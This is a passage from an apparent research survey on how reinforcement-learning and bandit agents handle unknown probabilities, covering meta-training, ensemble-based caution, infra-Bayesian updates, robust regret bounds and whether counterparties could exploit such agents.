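Ordinary meta-training tends to produce agents that are neutral about ambiguity, and the money pump does not work on them. In 2022, Grau-Moya and colleagues at DeepMind changed that training so that agents learned either to avoid or to seek unfamiliar marbles, depending on the rewards other unfamiliar marbles had given. They did not test a money pump on these agents, so any conclusion about exploiting them is an inference from how they work.

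### Why ordinary meta-training yields a single prior

Meta-training consists of many short episodes. In each one, the training program draws a new hidden setting, such as the mix of balls in an urn, and the agent must infer it from what it remembers of the episode.

Suppose half the episodes use an urn that is 70 percent red and the other half use one that is 30 percent red. The agent draws a ball, puts it back and predicts the next one. Among the episodes that start with a red ball, the second ball is also red in

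(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 58 percent

of cases. An agent that loses points for inaccurate forecasts therefore does best by forecasting 58 percent after a red ball. Bayes' rule gives the same number to someone who starts out thinking the two urns equally likely. Nobody has to program the rule into the agent, because the frequencies in the training data do the work of a prior.

*Bayes-optimal* agents maximise expected reward under a prior that they update by Bayes' rule. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) gives the general argument that meta-training leads to such agents. If θ is the hidden setting and π the agent's policy, training maximises

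E[R | π] = Σ p(θ) E[R | π, θ],

which it estimates by averaging the rewards from many sampled episodes. The only probabilities over settings in this formula are p(θ), the frequencies with which the developer's program samples them. A fully trained agent therefore treats an urn of unknown composition as a lottery over compositions, which makes it neutral about ambiguity.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained agents with optimal ones on ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two slot machines of unknown payout. Episodes lasted 20 steps, and the researchers chose tasks for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour exactly. The trained agents behaved almost identically to the optimal ones. Their internal states also corresponded closely to the statistics an optimal agent would track, such as the number of wins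 and losses on each machine.

Later results on harder tasks suggest that agents neutral about ambiguity can still have inaccurate beliefs. Kuo (2025) found in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* that agents can act almost optimally without forming the corresponding beliefs internally. On difficult tasks that required seeking information, standard agents struggled, while agents with an added module to predict their observations succeeded. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that the representations such agents learn lead to overconfident estimates.

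Nor does the argument for Bayes-optimality cover situations that training never sampled, such as an urn with a colour the agent has never seen.

### Disagreement as a signal of novelty

Grau-Moya and colleagues set out to control what an agent does in such cases. Their agents choose between two urns of ten marbles and receive +1 if the marble drawn is green, −1 if it is red and 0 if it is white. The left urn holds marbles of a single colour, and the right urn holds a random mix.

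They first trained an *ensemble* of 20 neural networks on this game, separately and from different random starting weights. For each urn, a network outputs a *Q-value*, its estimate of the reward from choosing that urn. Training pushes all 20 networks toward the same values for familiar colours. It doesn't determine the values for an unfamiliar colour, so these depend on chance factors such as the starting weights, and the networks disagree.

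A separate network, the *top policy*, made the choice. The researchers froze the ensemble and trained the top policy on urns that could also contain blue marbles. The top policy received only its own memory, its last action and reward, and the mean and standard deviation of the 20 Q-values for each urn. Because blue was new to the ensemble, the ensemble's Q-values were spread out, and the top policy could learn what reward tends to follow such a spread. Blue marbles gave a reward of −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the agent. At test, the researchers replaced blue with yellow, which no part of the system had seen.

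| Stage | Left urn | Right urn |
|---|---|---|
| Training the ensemble | All white, all green or all red | Random mix of white, green and red |
| Training the top policy | As above, or all blue | Random mix of white, green, red and blue |
| Test | All white | Random mix of green, red and yellow |

Grau-Moya and colleagues warn that a top policy with direct access to the scene could bypass the ensemble and so be useless when something truly new appears. For example, it might learn that blue marbles are bad, which would not help it with yellow ones. The ensemble's signal also fades with experience, because once its members have trained on yellow marbles and their rewards, they agree about them, and the ambiguity becomes ordinary risk.

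The same researchers changed the training in a different way to produce attitudes to known risks. They multiplied the probability of each outcome in the training environment by e^(βV), where V is the agent's own estimate of that outcome's value. For small β, the agent then values an option at roughly its mean reward plus β times the variance of that reward. With a negative β, the agent has worse luck in training than the urn's contents imply, so it learns to avoid variable rewards. In both methods, the agent still learns to maximise its average reward, and only its experience changes.

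### How the trained agents chose

For each blue reward, the researchers trained five agents and tested them on all 66 possible right-hand urns, one for each way to divide ten marbles among three colours. They showed each agent every urn with the marbles listed in 100 different orders, because the order could affect its choice. This gave 33,000 choices per blue reward.

In the first version, the agent saw a full list of both urns' contents and made one choice. The ensemble's disagreement grew steadily with the number of yellow marbles, while its mean estimate still rose with the number of green ones. As the number of yellow marbles increased, agents that had lost reward on blue marbles chose the all-white urn more often, and agents that had gained from blue marbles chose it less often.

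In the second version, the agent had to discover the contents by drawing marbles over 20 steps. Every group began with the left urn, a sensible choice since drawing one marble reveals the colour of the other nine. After that, agents with bad experience of blue mostly stayed with the left urn, and the higher the blue reward had been, the more often agents chose the urn with yellow marbles. Avoidance has an extra drawback in this version, because an agent that stays away from the yellow marbles stops learning about them and can't find out that it has been too pessimistic.

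In the third test, the agent moved around a small grid-world room containing 20 marbles and could see two tiles in each direction. The ensemble had trained on green and red marbles. The top policy had also trained on blue ones, which were worth either +1 or −1. Gray marbles appeared only at test. Over 200 random layouts of 80 steps each, agents with good experience of blue picked up more of the gray marbles while still collecting green ones and avoiding red. Agents with bad experience of blue picked up fewer gray marbles. They also incurred some regret by collecting slightly fewer green marbles, which were harder to reach when the agents steered around both red and gray.

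The grid world provides weaker evidence that disagreement alone drives the behaviour, because the top policy received all the individual Q-values there and treated both an unusual mean and an unusual spread as signs of novelty.

### Aversion to the unknown or a pessimistic belief

The agents may have chosen as they did about yellow marbles because they dislike unknown odds, as Ellsberg's subjects did, or because they learned a single pessimistic belief, that unfamiliar marbles give a reward of about −1. The second explanation is plausible because the top policy learned to maximise its average reward given the signals it received, and for agents with a blue reward of −1, disagreement in the ensemble predicted bad marbles. Expecting the same of yellow marbles is an ordinary generalisation, though it may be wrong.

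The standard way to tell these explanations apart is to swap the winning and losing colours. Suppose an urn holds an unknown mix of green and red, and the agent is sure that 60 percent is red. If green pays +1 and red pays −1, a draw is worth −0.2 on average, so the agent prefers a certain zero. After the swap, a draw is worth +0.2, and the agent should choose the urn. A maxmin agent whose priors for red run from 40 to 60 percent values a draw at −0.2 in both cases, so it always avoids the urn. Grau-Moya and colleagues describe the swap only as a thought experiment and did not run it on their trained agents.

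The urns would need some changes to test for Ellsberg's pattern. The agents could see exactly how many yellow marbles an urn held and lacked only their payoff, so there was no unknown mix of winning and losing colours to swap. A tester could add a second payment rule, marked by a visible flag, that reverses the sign of each marble's usual reward. The ensemble would practise both rules with familiar colours. The top policy would meet blue marbles only under the ordinary rule, because blue marbles that paid −1 under one rule and +1 under the other would teach it that disagreement within the ensemble predicts neither a gain nor a loss on average. The test would then offer yellow marbles under both rules. An agent that avoided them both times would show something close to Ellsberg's pattern, whereas one that believed yellow pays −1 would choose them under the reversed rule.

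The safe alternative would also have to change, because an urn that always pays zero differs from the yellow urn in risk as well as ambiguity. Ellsberg's subjects compared two gambles, so a closer test would replace the white marbles with a known mix of green and red.

### What a counterparty could do

If the agents have learned a single belief about unfamiliar things, a counterparty can profit when that belief is wrong. Take an agent that expects −1 from yellow marbles and an urn with four green marbles and six yellow ones. The agent values the urn at (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2 a draw and would give it up for the all-white urn. If yellow marbles in fact pay nothing, the urn is worth 0.4 a draw, and a counterparty who knows this gains that amount by making the trade. An agent that had learned to expect 2 from unfamiliar marbles would overpay for an urn full of worthless yellow ones. (Grau-Moya's agents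 never traded, so both examples assume that they would trade according to their valuations.)

A counterparty could also steer such an agent without knowing anything more about the payoffs. Suppose two sellers offer equally good urns of green marbles, and one paints half of the other's marbles yellow without changing what they pay. An agent that avoids novelty then chooses the painter's urn. If the agent seeks novelty, the seller would paint its own marbles instead. Adding an unfamiliar feature may cost much less than improving an offer. The technique works until the agent's developers retrain the ensemble on the new feature.

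The rewards agents received in training for one unfamiliar colour determined how they responded to a different colour that appeared only later. Someone who could add a few highly rewarded unfamiliar options to an agent's training might therefore also make it seek out unfamiliar offers in general. It is unknown how far this would carry over from marbles to, for example, unfamiliar financial products.

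None of this amounts to a money pump. To test for one, researchers would have to teach the agents to trade tickets on familiar colours and to use news about them, then offer the sequence from the money-pump proof with an unfamiliar colour as the unknown event. They would also need a comparison group trained the same way but with a neutral attitude, since an agent might pay a needless fee because it had learned to trade badly. The swap test should come first, because an agent that merely has a pessimistic belief is not ambiguity-sensitive, so the proof does not apply to it. A separate test could let an adversary search for the unfamiliar features that cause the agent the largest losses, which would measure the steering directly.

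### Caution set by the designer

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that lets the designer choose how cautious an agent is, while the agent discovers which actions are cautious. The researchers trained 2,000 networks to predict rewards in a game with handwritten digits. Naming the digit correctly earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned 0, and asking for help always earned 0.25. At each step of its calculation, the method samples N of these networks and improves the agent's policy against the k that predict the lowest rewards. Setting k to 1 and N to 20 makes the agent very cautious.

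The researchers then showed the agents pictures of clothing and letters. When they computed a policy for each image separately, the most cautious agent asked for help with 89 percent of the clothing and 68 percent of the letters, but only 2 percent of ordinary digits. Its rates for clothing and letters were 46 and 69 times those of an agent that relied on a single network. When one policy had to cover all the images at once, the most cautious agent asked for help with only 29 percent of the clothing and 6 percent of the letters. This caution disappeared when the networks had seen only 1 percent of the training digits and had not yet learned that asking for help reliably brings a reward.

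The cautious agent failed to ask for help with letters such as "o" and "s", which look like digits. Any signal based on disagreement between networks has this weakness, because networks that have learned the same thing will agree about an unfamiliar object that resembles a familiar one. A counterparty could therefore get a bad offer past the agent by making the offer look ordinary.

In *Feeling Optimistic*, Beard, Butts and Gu (2023) let the user set a parameter that weights the worst and best expected values of each action, as alpha-maxmin does. In their sailing simulation, planning for the worst case could fail when the boat's movements were very uncertain, and a more optimistic setting did better at reaching the goals. The user knows the agent's attitude to unknown probabilities from having chosen it, whereas a developer using Grau-Moya's method has to find it by testing.

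### Caution and the data behind it

Many recent methods train an agent on a fixed dataset and have it rely on the lowest estimate from an ensemble. The agent then avoids whatever the data cover badly, so the people who collected the data influence what it avoids. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) illustrates this with the decision of when to replace a machine that is wearing out. A cautious operator replaces machines early and leaves little data about old ones, while a bolder operator leaves little data about early replacement. Collecting more records from the same operator may not fill the gap.

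Chenreddy and Delage also point out that taking the minimum for each action separately ignores how the actions' values are related. For the $100 tickets on urn B, one network might value "red" at $70 and "black" at $30, while another values them the other way round. The separate minimums are $30 each, so tossing a coin between the tickets also appears to be worth $30. They allow the agent to use the minimum over whole networks instead. Both networks value the coin toss at $50, so the agent can recognise it as a hedge, which leaves a counterparty with less to gain.

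*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates caution about known risks from caution about missing data. A simulated car can take a safe detour or a short route that is better on average but crashes in about 27 percent of drives. Two agents pursue the same risk-averse objective. One uses only its best estimate of the danger. When the dataset contains too few observations of the hazard, that estimate doesn't reflect the risk, so the agent takes the short route despite its risk aversion. The other keeps a set of plausible estimates and takes the detour from the start. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea while the agent is still exploring. Their agent must satisfy its safety constraints under each of several sampled models of its surroundings, and they have tested it in simulation and on real robots.

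Moderate caution is harder to train than extreme caution. Most reinforcement learning relies on *dynamic programming*, which works out the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues prove in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that, for a broad class of objectives, dynamic programming is possible only if the agent plans for the worst case, plans for the best case or is neutral. An agent with an attitude in between has to take more of its history into account or optimise its whole policy directly. Most ways of escaping the money pump also depend on the agent's history. Grau-Moya's top policy avoids the restriction because it maximises ordinary expected reward and gets its caution from its inputs.

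### Handing over to a mentor

An agent can also ask a mentor for guidance when a situation is too far from anything it has experienced, as in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). That agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time, even where some mistakes can't be undone.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get this kind of caution from a single prior. Their theoretical agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards it has little left to gain and a great deal to lose, so it avoids anything new enough that its experience can't rule out disaster. If it gives probability p to receiving −L from now on, the value it predicts is at most

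1 − (L + 1)p.

The agent hands control to a mentor when the predicted value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once the probability of disaster, p, reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of disaster is enough. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent never causes an event that a short program can recognise unless a mentor has already caused it. They also prove that the agent eventually performs as well as its best mentor.

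Because the agent plans with one prior, its own choices are not ambiguity-sensitive in the sense that the money-pump proof requires. But it does not distinguish good novelty from bad, so a counterparty could make it hand over control by presenting something strange. Ebtekar and Cohen's results limit how often this can work. If the true environment (including any counterparty) never pays a negative reward, the expected number of steps on which the safety rule hands over control is at most

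L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step and w is the weight its prior gives to the true environment. The limit is finite but can be large. With L at 999, γ at 0.9 and w at one in a thousand, it is about 69,000 steps. Raising L strengthens the safety guarantee and also raises this limit. The agent itself is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether a practical version can strike a useful balance between safety and performance.

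## Bandit agents that plan for the worst case

An agent can plan for the worst case over a set of priors and still escape the money pump if it keeps track of what its plan would have earned if it had observed something different. The update rule in *infra-Bayesianism* does this. Diffractor and Vanessa began to set out this theory of learning in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented the theory for small gambling problems in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent avoids a disaster that a Bayesian agent with a bad prior fails to avoid, but it gives up nearly all the available gain when the danger is absent.

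### Slot machines with an opponent

In a *bandit* problem, an agent pulls one of several slot machines, called arms, each round. It sees only that arm's outcome, so it has to divide its pulls between finding out which arm is best and using that arm. In the standard version, each arm has a fixed chance of paying. In a *robust* bandit, each arm has a set of probability distributions, and an adversary picks one of them every round. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced this setting and showed that it amounts to a game between two players with opposite interests.

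A *robust Markov decision process* extends the idea to environments that change as the agent acts. Each state and action has a set of distributions over the next state and the reward, and the adversary may choose a different distribution from that set each time.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that manages a portfolio. Some price movements are merely hard to predict, but others come from traders who have studied the system's past behaviour and want to profit from it. No fixed probability describes what these traders will do next, but the system may know some limits on what they can do.

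### An update that keeps an account

Aryal's agent stores its beliefs as *affine measures*. Each consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset b. If f is the return that a plan earns on each history, the affine measure values the plan at

λ E_μ[f] + b.

The agent keeps a set of affine measures, each with a scale and an offset, and values a plan at the lowest value any of them gives. The offset accounts for the value from histories that the agent's observations have ruled out. Before the agent observes anything, with every scale at 1 and every offset at 0, this rule is maxmin expected utility.

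The agent can combine hypotheses in two ways. If a coin toss decided which of two urns it faces, the agent gives each urn a weight of one half and averages, as a Bayesian would. If it has no basis for weights, it puts both hypotheses in an unweighted set and values each plan under whichever hypothesis is worse for that plan. It can also nest the two methods, for example by averaging over one question and planning for the worst on another.

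When the agent observes something, each affine measure changes as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

Here L is 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on the rest, and g is the return over whole histories. The update adds to the offset what the agent's plan would have earned on the histories that no longer fit, weighted by their probability, whereas ordinary conditioning discards those histories. The agent then shifts and rescales the set so that a return of 0 is again worth 0 and a return of 1 is worth 1, which doesn't affect how it ranks its options.

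If the set contains only one measure, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this in four two-armed bandits, where the two agents' results matched when they used the same hypotheses and random numbers.

### The coin and the urn again

In Elga and Gustafsson's money pump, the agent holds a ticket that pays out if a fair coin lands heads (H), less $1. Another event, U, has a chance u between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent can pay a fee to avoid learning whether H and U match, meaning that both happen or neither does. If it learns this, it may exchange its ticket and the $1 deduction for a ticket that pays out if U happens.

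Suppose the agent plans to take the U ticket after a match and keep its package after a mismatch. A match in which U is true has probability 0.5u and pays $100. A mismatch has probability 0.5(1 − u) of coming with heads, which leaves the agent with $99, and probability 0.5u of coming with tails, which costs it $1. The expected value of the plan is

50u + 49.5(1 − u) − 0.5u = 49.5.

The plan is therefore worth $49.50 regardless of the probability of U. Keeping the package without hearing the news is worth only $49, even before the fee, so the agent doesn't pay it.

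After a mismatch, the infra-Bayesian agent must still carry out the plan, which an agent that updates each prior separately would abandon. The infra-Bayesian agent adds an offset to the value of each option. The offset is 50u, the amount the plan would have earned from a match.

| Choice after a mismatch | Value on the remaining branch | Offset | Total | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the package | 49.5 − 50u | 50u | 49.5 | $49.50 |
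| Take the U ticket | 50u | 50u | 100u | $30 |

After a mismatch, the package does badly if u is high, but the offset accounts for the fact that a match would then have paid well, so the agent keeps its package. After a match, the total is $49.50 for making the exchange and $49 for keeping the package, so the agent makes the exchange. It follows its plan in both cases and pays nothing.

Avoiding exploitation this way violates Learning Elimination, because the agent's choice depends on what it would have earned in states that the news has ruled out. For example, after the same mismatch, an agent that began with a not-H ticket minus $1 would have an offset of 50(1 − u) and would prefer the not-H ticket to the H ticket.

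The offset protects an agent only if it fits that agent's own position. If the second agent used the first one's offset, it would value its package at $29.50 after a mismatch and the not-U ticket at $50. It would foresee exchanging the package for the ticket and would pay the fee to prevent this. A system that loses the record of its plan therefore loses its protection. These figures come from applying the update rule by hand, because Aryal's program can't handle sequences of connected decisions.

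A robust decision process would let the adversary choose the chance of heads again after either piece of news. This amounts to Hill's rectangular set of priors and has the same drawback, which is that the agent treats a fair coin as possibly biased.

Aryal's agent evaluates whole policies, so it can also deal with a counterparty that predicts its choices. In Aryal's version of *Newcomb's problem*, a clear box holds $1, and a closed box holds $10 only if a predictor forecast that the agent would leave the clear box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average, and taking both earns 1 + 10(1 − α). Taking only the closed box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent switched to it at that point. But the agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, so it had nothing to learn.

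### Two arms with known limits

In Aryal and colleagues' first test of caution, each of two arms gives a reward of either 1 or 0. Arm 1 gives 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change every round in a way the agent doesn't know. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, whose average reward is at least 0.4, whereas arm 1's might be only 0.3.

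The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. An agent certain that the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls arm 1. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round compared with the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent's largest loss is 0.3 a round, which occurs when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed chances would also choose arm 2, since its average chance is 0.6 and arm 1's is 0.5. The experiment therefore shows the harm a bad prior can do, but not that a set of priors does better than a reasonable single one. The two approaches would lead to different choices if arm 1's chance could range from 0.3 to 0.9 and arm 2's from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent with the uniform prior would then choose arm 1, while the agent that plans for the worst case would still choose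 arm 2.

Planning for the worst-case reward also differs from keeping the worst-case regret low. In the original test, an agent that pulled arm 1 at random three eighths of the time would earn, on average, at most about 0.19 less per round than the better arm, but its guaranteed reward would be slightly below 0.4.

Evidence that arm 1 has been yielding more reward doesn't change the infra-Bayesian agent's choice here. Aryal and colleagues defend this by arguing that an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its chance of reward once the agent switched. The defence is sound if such an adversary may exist, but if the chances are fixed, the agent misses whatever it could have learned.

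### A trap in the better arm

The second test allows some learning. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the agent occasionally loses 1,000 when it chooses the 0.7 arm. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is which, but none to whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to the risky world.

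| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm with the highest expected reward. Aryal and colleagues also tried *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as if it were true. With the badly wrong prior, Thompson sampling lowered the median regret only to 595.2.

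The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. On these assumptions, a pull of the trapped arm earns 9.6 less on average than a pull of the other arm, and a pull of the worse arm in a safe world earns 0.4 less than a pull of the better one. In the median risky world, the infra-Bayesian agent therefore pulled the trapped arm once, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior pulled it more than 60 times. In the median safe world, the infra-Bayesian agent pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It had little chance of discovering its mistake, because it could learn whether the better arm was trapped only by pulling it.

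On the same figures, an agent that always pulls the better arm loses 960 in a risky world, and one that always pulls the worse arm loses 40 in a safe world. Caution is therefore better on average if more than 4 percent of worlds are risky. A greedy Bayesian agent likewise avoids the arm it thinks is better whenever it gives the risky world a probability above 4 percent. Aryal and colleagues gave their mistaken agent a prior of 1 percent on the risky world, but with a prior of 50 percent it would have been cautious too.

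Instead of choosing that probability, the infra-Bayesian agent's designer has to decide which worlds to put in the set. The agent avoided the trap because its set included worlds with a trap in the better arm. If the designer adds every imaginable danger, the agent will give up a great deal of reward to avoid dangers that don't exist.

### How a wrong model loses money

The mistaken Bayesian agent lost its money to chance, but a counterparty can cause the same kind of loss deliberately. With a prior of 1 percent, the agent values a pull of the better arm at about 0.6, but in a risky world that pull is worth −9.3. A seller who knew the world was risky could charge nearly 0.6 for each pull, and the agent would lose about 9.9 per pull on average.

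More experience doesn't always correct a wrong model, because Bayes' rule only moves weight among the hypotheses the agent started with. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning therefore assume *realizability*, meaning that one of these hypotheses is true. This assumption is doubtful when people or machines are adapting to the agent.

Suppose a Bayesian agent assumes an arm has a fixed chance of winning, either 0.3 or 0.7, and assigns equal probability to each. A counterparty actually sets the chance each round, anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. For 20 rounds it sets the chance at 0.7 and keeps the stakes at pennies. A typical run has 14 wins and 6 losses. Each win multiplies the agent's odds in favour of 0.7 by 7/3, and each loss divides them by 7/3, so the odds reach (7/3)^8, or about 880 to 1.

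The agent will now pay almost $70 for a ticket that pays $100 on a win. The counterparty lowers the chance of winning to 0.3, which makes the ticket worth $30, and gains about $40 on average from the first sale. After ten more typical rounds, with three wins and seven losses, the agent would still pay over $68. It has applied Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but it loses money because every hypothesis it considers has a fixed chance of winning.

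A maxmin agent that allows for any chance between 0.3 and 0.7 in every round pays no more than $30 for a ticket, and the counterparty can't make the ticket worth less than $30. But this agent also turns down a $40 ticket during the first 20 rounds, when the ticket is worth $70. And if the counterparty could lower the chance to 0.1, the agent would lose up to $20 a ticket on average. Using a set of priors makes it easier to include the truth, but a counterparty can still profit if the set leaves it out.

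### Guarantees while the agent is learning

An agent may know that its opponent faces limits without knowing what they are. In a robust bandit, it starts with a class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a set of distributions to every arm. The adversary stays within the sets of one of them, the true hypothesis. If h is a hypothesis and r(x, y) is the reward when arm x produces outcome y, the guaranteed value of the arm is

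v_h(x) = min { E_P[r(x, y)] : P in h(x) }.

Let V* be the highest guaranteed value of any arm under the true hypothesis. The regret over T rounds is then

R_T = T V* − E[total reward].

This is a lower standard than the regret in the trap bandit, because it compares the agent only with what the best arm guarantees. In the test with two intervals, V* is 0.4, so an agent that always pulls arm 2 has no regret of this kind even if arm 1 would have earned it 0.3 more per round. Appel and Kosoy adopt this standard partly because, in some robust decision processes, regret against the best action in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

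If regret grows in proportion to √T, the average regret per round approaches zero. Ignoring constants, total regret over a million rounds would be 1,000, or 0.001 per round. Average regret is close to the game-theoretic measure of exploitability, since it limits how far an opponent can push the agent's average payoff below the value of the game while the agent is still learning which game it is in.

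An agent with low regret of this kind need not stay cautious forever. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent competes with whichever of them guarantees the most. If arm 1 always has at least a 0.6 chance of paying out, and the class includes a hypothesis to that effect, an agent with low regret will eventually earn about 0.6 a round or more. A cautious agent's ability to benefit from a favorable environment therefore depends on whether its designer included hypotheses that describe it.

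Appel and Kosoy prove such guarantees for a broad range of problems. In *robust linear bandits*, linear equations determine which distributions the adversary may choose for each arm. There they reduce the bound's dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis class from Z², in Kosoy's earlier work, to Z. For robust decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, they prove a bound of about

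H √(S³AT),

up to logarithmic factors. The previous best bound grew as T to the power 2/3, so the new one is lower when there are enough episodes.

To help protect the learner from real opponents, the method forecasts outcomes by running an imaginary prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray outside the sets it allows. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. A bettor that kept profiting would eventually hold more than that total, which is impossible, so the forecasts can't keep straying outside the true hypothesis's sets. With 1,000 hypotheses, the method's total squared error stays below about 12 with 99 percent probability, however many rounds there are.

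An additional bettor profits when the market forecasts too much reward. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm yields 0.8, and the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis, so the bettor for that hypothesis gains nothing, but the agent would receive less than forecast every round. The additional bettor prevents this error from persisting.

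The guarantees assume bounded rewards and apply to totals over many rounds, so they don't rule out a single loss that the agent can't recover from. The bound for decision processes also assumes that the agent starts afresh each episode.

### What a computer can run

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm may take too long to compute. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a linear case in which a learner needs only polynomial time, meaning that its computing time grows at most as a power of the problem's size. The arms and outcomes are points in balls, possibly of many dimensions, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the adversary's average outcome must satisfy. The learner's regret grows roughly as √T, and they show that no learner can do substantially better.

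The learner keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of the combinations of arms and average outcomes it knows the adversary can produce. In the simpler of two versions, it picks the arm whose worst outcome inside the ellipsoid is best and pulls it for a fixed number of rounds. If the average outcome over those rounds falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so few are needed. The learner never has to learn about moves that the adversary could make but doesn't.

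This version has regret of about T^(2/3), because the learner sometimes keeps pulling an arm after the evidence is strong enough to show that something is wrong. In the better version, the learner moves on as soon as the evidence is that strong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found this improvement when Kosoy and Pathak gave it their notes.

Both versions are optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the adversary will do within it. Optimism gives the learner a reason to try an arm that may turn out better than feared. Aryal's agent in the trap bandit had no such reason, because it was pessimistic about which kind of world it was in. An optimistic learner would have pulled the better arm more often, which would have increased its reward in the safe worlds and led to more catastrophes in the risky ones.

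Li, Fei and Fei (2025), in *Randomized Optimal Control Problem via Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty*, study agents that act continuously and plan for the worst case over a range of possible volatility. In the linear-quadratic case they solve, the amount of random experimenting in the best policy depends on that range, but the loss from experimenting doesn't.

Small changes to Kosoy and Pathak's problem make it *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient way to solve it would also give efficient ways to solve a large class of problems for which none is known. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes come from a simplex (the shape formed by all ways of dividing a probability among several results) instead of a ball, or if the arms come from a general shape with flat faces. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and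 Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy and only the learning is hard.

Choosing among a short list of offers is much easier. With finitely many arms, the established algorithm Exp3 achieves regret of about √T in polynomial time, even though the adversary can change the rewards every round. The problem is harder when there are very many actions and the agent must use what it learned from some of them to judge the others.

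### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

An agent can lose to a counterparty if its range of expectations is too narrow, and it misses good opportunities if the range is too wide. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, counts both kinds of mistake in a setting without probabilities. Each round, the learner sees a situation, predicts a set of possible results, and then sees one result. The true hypothesis specifies which results are possible in each situation, just as the laws of physics limit where a car can be a second from now without determining what its driver will do.

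The learner makes an *overconfidence* mistake if the actual result is outside its predicted set, and an *underconfidence* mistake if the set includes a result that the true hypothesis rules out. It notices every overconfidence mistake but gets no signal when it makes an underconfidence mistake, because a result that has not occurred may still be possible.

Kosoy proves that the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or equals N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

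One of Kosoy's examples shows where the √N in the bound for N rounds comes from. The result is always 1 in one situation, which the learner can't identify in advance, and can be 0 or 1 in every other situation. A learner can predict "0 or 1" in each situation until that situation has come up √N times without a 0, then predict 1 until it sees a 0 there. It makes at most √N underconfidence mistakes in the special situation. Each overconfidence mistake elsewhere requires √N earlier rounds in the same situation, so there can be at most √N of those as well. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most 200 mistakes. Switching to 1 sooner would let an adversary make it overconfident more often, while switching later would keep it underconfident for longer.

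These results still assume that the true hypothesis is in the learner's class. Kosoy reports that early attempts to drop this assumption suggest the classical methods don't carry over.

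## Language models choosing between known and unknown urns

A language model has no setting for its attitude to unknown probabilities, so researchers have to infer it from the model's choices. In recent experiments, several models chose the known urn almost every time. But only one of the designs tested both colours, and in that one, choosing the known urn cost nothing. It is therefore unclear whether these models would give anything up to avoid unknown odds, which an agent must be willing to do for a money pump to work on it.

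### Betting on red

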